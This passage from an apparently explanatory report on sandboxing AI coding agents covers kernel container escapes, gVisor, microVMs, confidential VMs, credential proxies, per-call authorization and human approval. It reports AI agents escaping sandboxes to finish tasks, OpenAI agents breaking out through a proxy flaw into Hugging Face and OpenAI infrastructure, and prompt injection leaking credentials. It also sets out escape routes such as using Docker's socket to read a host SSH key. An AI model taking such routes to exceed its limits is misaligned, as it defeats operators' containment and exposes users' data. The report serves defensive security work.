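Two weeks later, Google Cloud reported another container escape, called Fragnesia, which affected GKE machines running Ubuntu but not those running Google's Container-Optimized OS. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists public attack code for Copy Fail, Fragnesia and a third flaw, Dirty Decrypt, but marks only Copy Fail as actively exploited. In October, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported six more Linux flaws. One had a working attack and no merged fix, so installing updates promptly would not have protected against it.

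The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* warns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in cgroups v1 that lets them escape from a container to the host. The flaw affects unpatched kernels with v1 enabled, which is another reason to use only v2.

The evidence about AI models comes partly from companies that sell AI or security services. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that an autonomous system from the security company XBOW did most of the work of finding a kernel flaw that human reviewers had missed. An attacker needs network administration rights to use the flaw, and Docker withholds those from containers by default. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it exploited a flaw in Linux's network code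 to run commands as administrator on some servers. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fix at the time. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, but it does not say whether they used a kernel flaw. In a 2026 test by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in containers, and stronger models have appeared since.

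The Cybernews report cites a count by the security company Depthfirst of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. This figure exaggerates the problem because kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, so most of these vulnerabilities would not let an agent escape a container.

The third step is still well supported, because a few reachable flaws a year are enough. How much the conclusion matters depends on the damage a takeover would do. One escape on a server that runs agents for many customers can expose all of them, while an escape on a developer's laptop exposes one person's files and credentials, which may be serious enough to matter.

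### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the agent and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program on the host. When pytest opens a file in the project folder:

1. Pytest makes the usual system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, before the host kernel acts on it.
3. The Sentry checks its own records of the sandbox's processes, files and permissions.
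4. If it needs something from the host, such as the file's contents, it makes one of a small set of host system calls or asks a helper process.
5. It returns the result to pytest.

The Sentry can handle many calls without the host, such as a request for the list of running processes. A seccomp filter restricts the host calls that the Sentry can make. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore also needs a flaw in the small part of the host kernel that remains reachable.

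Google's bulletins give some evidence that this works. They list containers in GKE Sandbox, which uses gVisor, as unaffected by Copy Fail and Fragnesia. Google develops gVisor and so has an interest in its reputation, but a false report would have left its own customers exposed to attack.

gVisor has to reimplement the system calls that programs use, so compatibility is a common worry. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agent programs in separate gVisor sandboxes, together with a web browser, a chat server and the models themselves. They also ran Docker inside gVisor, so that an agent could start containers without access to the host's Docker service. An administrator inside the sandbox had no such rights on the host. One set of containers needed fixed network addresses because Docker's way of looking up names did not work with gVisor's network code.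 Perot and Chen work on gVisor, and they call the setup impractical. It demonstrates compatibility, but it includes no attacks or speed measurements. The best available cost estimate for agents is still Maiti's, that files take 20–40% longer to read in sequence.

gVisor does not cover work that happens before it starts. A program called containerd prepares each container on the host, and Google Cloud disclosed several flaws in it that affected all GKE configurations. One let an attacker read files on the host. Another let a malicious image exhaust containerd's own memory, which a memory limit on the agent's group would not prevent.

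### MicroVMs

A virtual machine goes further by running a complete kernel on virtual hardware. The agent's system calls go to this *guest kernel* and do not reach the host kernel at all. A *microVM* leaves out most of the virtual devices that a full virtual machine offers, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less code to probe. On Linux, it works like this:

1. A program called a *virtual machine monitor* starts as an ordinary process on the host and sets aside memory for the guest.
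2. It asks KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features, to create virtual processors.
3. It loads the guest kernel, which starts the agent.
4. When pytest opens a file, the guest kernel handles the call.
5. If the guest kernel needs the disk or the network, it sends a request to a virtual device. The monitor or KVM then carries out the request on the host.

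An agent that exploits Copy Fail in the guest becomes administrator of the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor.

Fedora Magazine describes how to run Claude Code in a microVM with Podman, a program similar to Docker. A single option makes Podman start each container as a microVM, which takes hundreds of milliseconds. The default memory is too small for a coding agent, so the sample configuration sets it to 4,096 MB and allows four processors. The microVM also starts as administrator instead of as the user named in the container image, so a startup script has to switch to an ordinary account.

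The sample configuration protects the host better than the agent's credentials. It gives the microVM access to the project folder and to a permanent folder containing Claude's login details, and it doesn't restrict network access. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent read the login details and send them out without escaping the microVM. Fedora Magazine warns that a microVM is "not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full or cloud-hosted virtual machine for dangerous software.

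Anthropic has changed how much of Claude Cowork runs inside the virtual machine. The first version ran the whole agent program there, so any failure during startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the program outside and kept only code execution inside, so the agent can now help diagnose a virtual machine that fails to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, only the two that work outside the guest kernel would survive an agent that became administrator of the guest.

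### Confidential virtual machines

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the agent, but the host can still read everything in the agent's memory. On a rented server, the cloud company, or anyone who has broken into its systems, can read the agent's prompts and credentials. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host cannot obtain. The processor also signs a report on the software that started in the guest, so the user can check that software before sending any secrets. This check is called *attestation*.

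Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a system called Omega on this technology (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). They assume an attacker who controls the cloud's host software, storage and network. Giving each agent its own confidential machine would be slow and expensive, so Omega puts many agents in one and uses three hardware privilege levels to separate them. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level, Omega's platform and the program that manages the agents run at the middle level, and the agents and models run at the lowest. An agent cannot read memory that belongs to a higher level.

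A session has the following steps:

1. The processor records a cryptographic fingerprint of the trusted monitor, and the monitor checks the rest of the platform as it loads.
2. The platform verifies the graphics processor that will run the model and opens an encrypted connection to it.
3. The user sends a random number and receives a signed report that includes it, which proves that the report is new.
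4. The user checks the report and agrees on an encryption key with the platform.
5. The agent starts. Whenever it calls a tool or contacts another agent, the managing program checks the request against a policy.
6. The user receives the result with a second report, covering the agent, the model, the policy, the input and the output.

Only the parts that have changed need new fingerprints for the second report. Omega can reuse the results of the platform check, which takes 8.3 seconds, and the model check, which takes 15.6 seconds. The input and output add about 0.2 seconds.

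The policy check is useful even when the cloud company is honest. Bodea and colleagues ran five kinds of prompt-injection attack against an agent with simulated tools. Policies cut the attacks' success rate from 90–100% to zero, although for one kind this depended on a user refusing the action. The team wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, so the result shows that the checks work when someone has anticipated the attack. Even when an attack was blocked, the agent did not always complete its task. The strongest model chose the correct tool for 99% of requests without an attack, 71.2% under attack and 81% under attack with policies.

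Omega's agents share the platform software inside their confidential machine, so a flaw in that software could expose all of them, as a flaw in a shared kernel could on a larger scale. The prototype also lacked the separation by privilege level. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that this separation would add at most 0.03% to the total time. Nobody has tested whether the complete design keeps agents apart.

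Attestation proves which software started, but it does not prove that the software is free of flaws or that the agent does what the user wants. Omega also does not defend against physical attacks, leaks through shared hardware or denial of service, so the host can still switch the agent off. On a developer's own laptop, protection from the host has little value because the developer controls the host. It can also be a drawback, because a responder who freezes a suspicious agent from outside could not examine its memory.

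### What the isolation costs

Bodea and colleagues measured containers, ordinary virtual machines, confidential virtual machines and Omega on one large server, which makes their figures easier to compare than results from separate tests:

| Arrangement | Start-up time | Memory for idle agents | Small random reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One container per agent | About 0.03 s | 1.54 GiB less than Omega | No figure |
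| Omega, many agents in one machine | About 0.1 s | Baseline | No figure |
| One virtual machine per agent | 6.5 s | 5.66 times Omega's | 380,000 |
| One confidential machine per agent | 18.1 s | 10.55 times Omega's | 273,000 |

The first two start-up times follow from ratios that Bodea and colleagues report. Without a virtual machine, the server handled 629,000 reads a second, so an ordinary virtual machine reached about 60% of full speed and a confidential one 43%. Writes slowed less, by 13% in the ordinary virtual machine and 27% in the confidential one. These tests used 4 KB blocks at random positions on the disk. A test suite that mostly reads cached files would slow down less.

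The ordinary virtual machines that took 6.5 seconds to start were full ones, with complete firmware and many virtual devices. That figure does not apply to microVMs, which start in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine. Starting a fresh machine for each of 300 commands would add more than half an hour at 6.5 seconds each, or a minute and a half at 0.3 seconds. Either delay is tolerable if a machine starts only once per session.

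Confidential machines also limit how many agents a server can run. AMD's current technology allows about 500 confidential machines on one server, whereas DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds for a confidential machine, about 22 times as long as for a container.

Once an agent is running, the model takes up most of the time and the differences shrink. Exchanges in Omega took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers. Part of the extra time came from the graphics processor's confidential mode, which the containers and ordinary virtual machines did not use.

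### A control group around the virtual machine

A virtual machine runs on the host as a monitor process, which uses memory and processor time like any other process. The supervisor can put the monitor in the control group `agent-1`, so that the group's limits apply to the whole virtual machine.

With Fedora Magazine's settings, the guest has 4,096 MB. The memory spike peaks at 4,060 MB, which would leave 36 MB for the guest kernel and everything else. The guest kernel would probably kill a process, and the developer's database on the host would be safe. The monitor and the host's buffers for the guest's disk and network traffic also need memory beyond the guest's 4,096 MB. The group's limit therefore needs to be somewhat higher than the guest's memory, because a limit of exactly 4,096 MB could make the host kernel kill the monitor and end the entire session.

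After the spike, the guest kernel marks the memory as free, but the host does not automatically get it back. Unless the virtual machine can return unused memory, the monitor can hold nearly 4 GB for the rest of the session. This makes memory harder to overcommit than with containers.

Each virtual processor is a thread of the monitor, so four of them can keep four real processors busy. Setting `cpu.max` to two processors' worth of time halves that limit without changing the guest. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` ends the monitor and every process in the guest, including the surviving test server, without giving the guest a chance to save its data.

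Control groups inside the guest are still useful, for example to give each tool call its own memory limit. An agent that gains root access in the guest can remove those limits but not the ones set on the host.

Access rules are harder to move. An eBPF rule on the host cannot detect pytest opening a file on the guest's own disk, because this appears on the host only as the monitor reading a disk image. Shared folders are an exception. A host process opens those files for the guest, so a host rule that applies to this process can still block access to `.ssh`.

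### Where a separate kernel falls short

*Virtual machine software has flaws too.* *USN-7864-1* (2025), an Ubuntu security notice reposted by devicebase, describes a flaw called VMSCAPE that, on certain processors, could let an attacker in a virtual machine obtain sensitive information from the host. The extra boundary still helps, since most attacks need two flaws, but the two are not fully independent because KVM is part of the host's kernel. An agent might also bypass the virtual machine and attack the host directly if the guest can connect to a network service on the host that has a flaw like the one Anthropic exploited.

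*Graphics processors are hard to share.* The usual method gives one virtual machine the entire device. Some NVIDIA processors can be split into at most seven parts. gVisor can share a graphics processor by forwarding requests to the host's driver, which adds that driver to the trusted base. Most coding agents do not need direct access, because the model runs elsewhere. Omega and the system by Perot and Chen both run the model as a separate service that the agents contact. An agent that writes or tests software for graphics processors would still need a device, so sharing remains a problem for such agents.

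*Many harms don't require a kernel flaw.* The attack on Cowork sent files through an approved connection while the virtual machine worked as intended. Build scripts in the shared project folder are a weak point for microVMs as well as containers, and so is the host's Docker service if the guest can reach it. Of the five test situations, a separate kernel by itself protects against only the kernel flaw. In the other four, it helps only to the extent that someone has limited what the guest can reach.

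### Scoring sandboxes

The last objection suggests judging a sandbox by more than the type of kernel it uses. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a scoring system for this purpose. The system comes from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

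| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No protection | The agent can read all the user's files |
| 1 | The program can ignore or bypass it | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock rules |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | A machine with no network device |

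Scoring each kind of protection separately shows when a product is strong in one area and weak in another. E2B, a service that runs agents in microVMs, gets 4 for separation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. The taxonomy calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, a common combination, a "false sense of security". It also distinguishes proxies that a program can ignore from those it cannot, a difference that product descriptions often leave unclear.

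The scores are less reliable as measurements. The scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* give control groups a 3 for resource limits, but a supervisor can raise those limits at any time, which does not fit the definition of 3. A protection should score 1 if the agent has any way to bypass it, yet Claude Code gets a 3 for separation from the host even though it can run commands outside its sandbox. MicroVMs and confidential virtual machines both get a 4, although only confidential virtual machines protect the agent from the host. A boundary that scores 4 can also have flaws, as VMSCAPE shows.

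The taxonomy's first version is still awaiting community review. TechRadar notes that nearly all its product scores come from documentation, not hands-on tests, and such scores are preliminary under the scoring rules. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist of layers than as a ranking.

The TechRadar article also tries to score the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped before they broke into Hugging Face. The network layer would get about a 2 because all traffic had to pass through a proxy. The agents escaped through an unknown flaw in that proxy. OpenAI had published too little to score resource limits or file access. The article also finds that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails. The ability to freeze or kill every process in a governed cgroup would therefore earn no points.

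## Permitted services, network access and credentials

An agent that cannot break out of its control group or virtual machine can still send requests to any service the supervisor has left open to it. The service then acts with its own permissions, which are often wider than the agent's.

Suppose an eBPF rule stops every process in `agent-1` from opening the SSH key, but the project's tests use containers, so the supervisor has left Docker's socket open. The request to a helper service then works like this:

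1. The agent connects to the socket, which its rules allow.
2. It asks Docker to start a container that shares the host's disk.
3. Docker's service, which has administrator rights and its own control group, starts the container.
4. A process in the container opens the key. The kernel finds that the process is not in `agent-1`, so the rule does not apply.
5. Docker returns the container's output to the agent.

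Every process in `agent-1` stayed within the group's limits and access rules. A virtual machine would not change the result if the guest could reach the host's Docker service, because the request would leave the guest as ordinary network traffic. Control groups and virtual machines can both block the connection to a service, but neither controls what the service does with a request it receives.

### The confused deputy

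Docker's service is acting as a *confused deputy*, like the purchasing agent in the six agencies' example. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own folder so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same folder. A user who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

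*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition with four conditions. For a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), meaning operation r on object o:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D carries out r on o.

In the Docker example, U is the agent, D is Docker's service, and the privilege is reading the SSH key. The rules on `agent-1` establish only the first condition, because they stop the agent from reading the key but don't change Docker's privileges.

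Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a *capability*, a single item that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and could not give it one for the billing file without already holding that capability. An open file on Linux works much like a capability. Docker accepts paths, so it has to open files on the agent's behalf, which a helper service that accepted only open files would not need to do.

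The agent can itself be the deputy, tricked into misusing its access by whoever wrote a malicious web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so he too recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model.

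The helper can also act later, without a direct request. The agent stays in its sandbox and changes a file that a more privileged program outside then uses, as with the altered copy of Prettier. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw, according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026).

### What an allowlist lets in

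An *egress allowlist* names the destinations that an agent's outgoing traffic may reach and blocks the rest. According to NVIDIA (2026), OpenShell's proxy also checks the port and the calling program against its policy, so an administrator could let Git contact a code server but block a Python script from doing so. The agent can still reach the server by running Git.

In Abeles, in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, GitLab's threat research team points out a common mistake in writing these lists. People usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it and overlook the connections the service itself has. If an agent takes over an allowed service, it gains those connections too. An agent can also misuse some services without taking them over, so a short list may allow more than it appears to:

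| Allowed service | Why the agent needs it | What it may add to the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | To send prompts | Other customers' accounts at the same address, as in the Cowork attack |
| Package proxy | To download libraries | Every address the proxy can contact |
| Code server | To fetch and submit code | Build machines that run submitted code with their own credentials |
| Database | To run tests | Everything the database account can read or change |

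In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

Abeles recommends blocking administrative requests to package proxies, since a program that only downloads packages never needs to make them. He also recommends restricting the proxy's outgoing connections to the package registries it serves. This second restriction is more valuable because it can hold even after an attacker controls the proxy, provided a separate firewall enforces it. However, it will make some installations fail when a package fetches extra files from another site.

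Abeles also suggests monitoring the proxy. Its normal traffic is monotonous, so long connections, bulk uploads or a run of requests for packages that do not exist would stand out. More generally, he advises treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as though it were exposed to the public internet.

Default entries need the same scrutiny. When GitLab applies its sandbox, customers cannot remove four entries from the list of allowed destinations: `localhost`, `host.docker.internal`, their GitLab server and GitLab's workflow service. A Docker container uses `host.docker.internal` to reach its host, so the agent may be able to reach other services listening on the host. Those services should require a login even for local connections.

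### A stand-in credential with Nono

Services that require a login need a safe place to keep the credential. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* explains that agents on a developer's computer can read every environment variable in the shell session except three GitLab tokens, so any other key stored there is exposed.

Nono, an open-source sandbox from the company nolabs, lets a tool use a key without possessing it. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, it confines agents with Landlock on Linux and a similar feature, Seatbelt, on macOS. A tool call then works in these steps:

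1. Nono gives the tool a stand-in credential, along with access to only the files and network destinations that the call needs.
2. The tool sends its request with the stand-in.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox receives the request and obtains the real credential from a secure store, such as the operating system's keychain or a password manager.
4. The proxy inserts the real credential into the request and sends it to the approved service.
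5. The tool's authority expires when the call ends.

An injected instruction could still make the agent print the stand-in or send it to an attacker, but the stand-in would not work as a key at the real service. The proxy, however, becomes a valuable target. According to comments in Nono's source file *credential.rs*, the proxy loads credentials at startup. A proxy built this way holds all its keys in memory for as long as it needs them, so the agent must have no access to the proxy's process or settings.

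Docker uses the same pattern in its agent sandboxes. Its proxy overwrites the login header of matching requests, which should also help against an attack like the one on Cowork. If the agent tried to upload files with an attacker's key in that header, the proxy would replace the key with the user's own, and the files would go to the user's account. This would not help if the service also accepted a key elsewhere in the request.

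Nono's code lists ways to insert a credential into a web request, such as in a header or an address. The developer's SSH key must be handled differently because SSH does not send the private key. A separate program called an SSH agent can hold the key and sign login requests for other programs. As with Nono, this prevents those programs from stealing the key, but not from misusing it while they have access.

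### An identity for each agent with Agyn

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, present an open-source platform that runs agents on Kubernetes for whole organisations. It keeps secrets away from the agent by running the agent and its tools in separate containers:

1. A user sends a message to an agent, and Agyn's orchestrator looks up the secrets and settings that the agent's tools require.
2. The orchestrator requests a new network identity for this instance of the agent, in the form of a cryptographic certificate.
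3. Kubernetes starts the agent in one container and its tool servers in others. Each container has its own files and processes, and only the tool servers' containers normally receive secrets.
4. When the agent contacts a platform service, the connection establishes its identity before any application code runs. A policy decides whether this agent may reach the service.
5. A gateway passes the identity along to later services, and a separate permission system decides who may use or configure each agent.
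6. After five idle minutes by default, the orchestrator stops the agent and deletes its identity but keeps its files for the next message.

The identity in step 5 addresses the confused deputy problem by letting a service check the permissions of the agent that made a request, instead of relying on the service's own. The service can also distinguish between two agents that share a user ID. But the service has to make the permission check, and Docker's ordinary service would need extra software to do so.

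Separating the agent from the tool servers stops it from reading a secret in a server's files or memory. The agent can still ask the server to use the secret, though, and a badly written tool might include it in a reply. This is weaker protection than Benkovich and Valkov claim when they conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services. The saved files could also carry poisoned memory from one session to the next. Benkovich and Valkov list a firm spending limit among the features still missing.

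### A guarded channel with Grimlock

An agent that can open a connection of its own can avoid a proxy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, a design from the games company Roblox, use eBPF to send all of an agent's traffic through a *guard*, a proxy that checks each connection. Each agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, and each host has another one for its guard. When one agent contacts another on a different host:

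1. The first agent opens an ordinary connection, and eBPF redirects it to the local guard.
2. The local guard opens an encrypted connection to the guard on the other host.
3. Both guards calculate a value that is unique to this connection. Its inputs include a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the permissions requested.
4. The responding side returns an attestation report tied to that value.
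5. A verifier checks the report against the operator's policy and issues a short-lived *scope token* that lists the permissions granted.
6. The receiving guard checks the token, its expiry and its link to the connection before passing any data to the second agent.

The token is tied to one connection, so an attacker who copies it cannot use it on another. The checks require no changes to the agent's code, so its developer cannot forget to add them.

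The main uncertainty is which kernel runs the eBPF programs, which Wu and colleagues place at the sandbox boundary without specifying further. If they run in the guest's kernel, an agent that becomes administrator of the guest might remove them. If they run in the host's, the guarantee depends on a host that the design otherwise treats as untrusted.

Grimlock also needs a guard at both ends of the connection, so it suits connections between agents within one company better than connections to a public package server. Like ContractWarden's network restriction, it depends on intercepting every route, but it allows or blocks traffic based on the connection and permissions rather than on which files a process has read.

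None of the three projects comes with evidence that it withstands an attack:

| | Nono | Agyn | Grimlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can still do | Use the service through the proxy during a call | Ask a tool server for anything it offers | Send any message that the token's scope covers |
| What must work correctly | The kernel, the proxy, the credential store and the policy | The kernel, Kubernetes, the identity and permission systems, the gateway, the orchestrator and the tool servers | The processor's confidential mode, the measured software, the eBPF programs, both guards and the verifier |
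| Measurements reported | None | The developers' own feature comparison with four other platforms | None |

Nono has the most public use of the three, with more than 3,100 GitHub stars and over 80 contributors, though its popularity doesn't show that it is secure. It is also the most practical for one developer's machine because it needs neither a Kubernetes cluster nor confidential hardware.

### A valid credential and a harmful change

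Suppose the developer asks the agent to delete duplicate test records from a database that colleagues also use. The agent writes a deletion command with too broad a condition, which also deletes real customer records. The agent stayed in its control group, the database was on the allowlist, and the proxy inserted a valid credential. A certificate would have identified the right agent, and a token scoped to database writes would have allowed the command.

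OpenAI's invoice agent passed its checks in the same way. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should authorize each tool call based on the exact operation, its target and arguments, who delegated the authority, and where the text that prompted the action came from. The system could then distinguish a deletion the developer requested from one a web page suggested, though it would not catch the overly broad condition.

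Checks on a tool call's arguments are less common than checks on which tools an agent may use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three agent toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose the available tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. A payment tool might therefore accept any correctly formatted account number the model supplies.

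Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate sits between the model and the tool and refuses a call unless a policy lists the tool, the restricted arguments have approved values and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that identifies repeated requests. The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from a model's output.

In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a change to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a fixed test set. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", so such checks can have flaws too. An AI attacker that was told the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and all failed.

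The evidence about false alarms is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls in the test, but a control that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in five would do the same about 11% of the time. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each payment separately, so with a ceiling of $100, an agent could make 50 different valid payments of $100 to an approved account. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such combined effects as one of the two main unresolved problems in agent authorisation.

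### Narrower permissions

A policy can check the account number and amount in a payment. A database command is harder to check because it can be almost any text, so the supervisor would do better to restrict the agent's database account. That account could allow deletions only in a table of test records, or the agent could work on a copy of the database.

A restricted account or a copy of the data would have saved the customer records, but someone has to maintain either one. If the copy lacks the unusual record that makes a test fail, the agent can't reproduce the problem. Narrow permissions also need revision as tasks change, and a developer in a hurry may replace them with broad ones.

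David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers would lose access to tools that strangers may not use. On the example machine, an agent that had read a public web page could no longer write to the shared database. The rule would prevent many injections from causing harm, but it would interrupt ordinary work, because coding agents often read public documentation halfway through a task. A supervisor could have a separate agent read and summarize the page, although the page's instructions might still reach the main agent through the summary.

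### Human approval

A person who knows what a task is for can catch an inappropriate command even when every permission allows it. A beta feature in GitLab sorts tools into reading, writing and deleting. By default, agents can read without approval but need it to write or delete. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if a persistent error prevents the system from determining the rules, but a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". An administrator should therefore set a rule for each dangerous tool explicitly.

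Approval does not always come with isolation. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists a sandbox but no human approval for automated jobs. For agents in a code editor or terminal, it lists approval for terminal commands and for tool calls that write through GitLab's interface, but no sandbox. If a developer approves a harmful command by mistake, it can therefore run with the developer's own permissions.

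The most obvious drawback of reviewing each action is the time it takes. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates that spending 30 seconds on each of about 17,600 actions recorded in one attack would take 147 hours. Reviewing similar actions in groups would still take more than 52 hours. An ordinary session is much smaller, but reviewing 300 tool calls at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, probably longer than many developers would need to fix the test themselves.

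Frequent requests can also cause *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving without reading that NVIDIA warns about. Docker's calculation counts only time, as if the last review were as careful as the first. If only ten of the 300 calls need approval, the review takes five minutes and each request is more likely to get attention. But the rule that decides which calls need approval has to be right. A request for a web page looks like a read, but its address can contain a stolen key, so a rule that allows all reads without approval can miss a leak.

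The request also has to show the reviewer what the command will do. "Delete duplicate test records?" describes the agent's aim, and a tired developer would probably approve it. "This command will delete 48,000 records, including 6,200 customers" would reveal the mistake. The supervisor or the database should produce that count, because a compromised agent could report a false one.

### Actions that can be undone

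The supervisor can make changes reversible instead of preventing every bad one. For example, the database could mark records as deleted and remove them a week later, or keep regular snapshots. Only irreversible actions would then need approval, which reduces the number of approval requests.

Reversing an agent's changes takes storage and depends on someone noticing the damage in time. It can also undo other people's work. If the database takes hourly snapshots and a colleague adds records after the latest one, restoring that snapshot removes those records along with the agent's mistake. The agent must not have permission to delete the snapshots.

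A temporary copy is probably the easiest way to protect the shared database. The agent can delete anything in the copy, and the developer can check a command's effect there before running it on the real data. An email to a customer or a key sent to a stranger can't be recalled, so an agent that needs access to email or keys should have to ask for permission each time.
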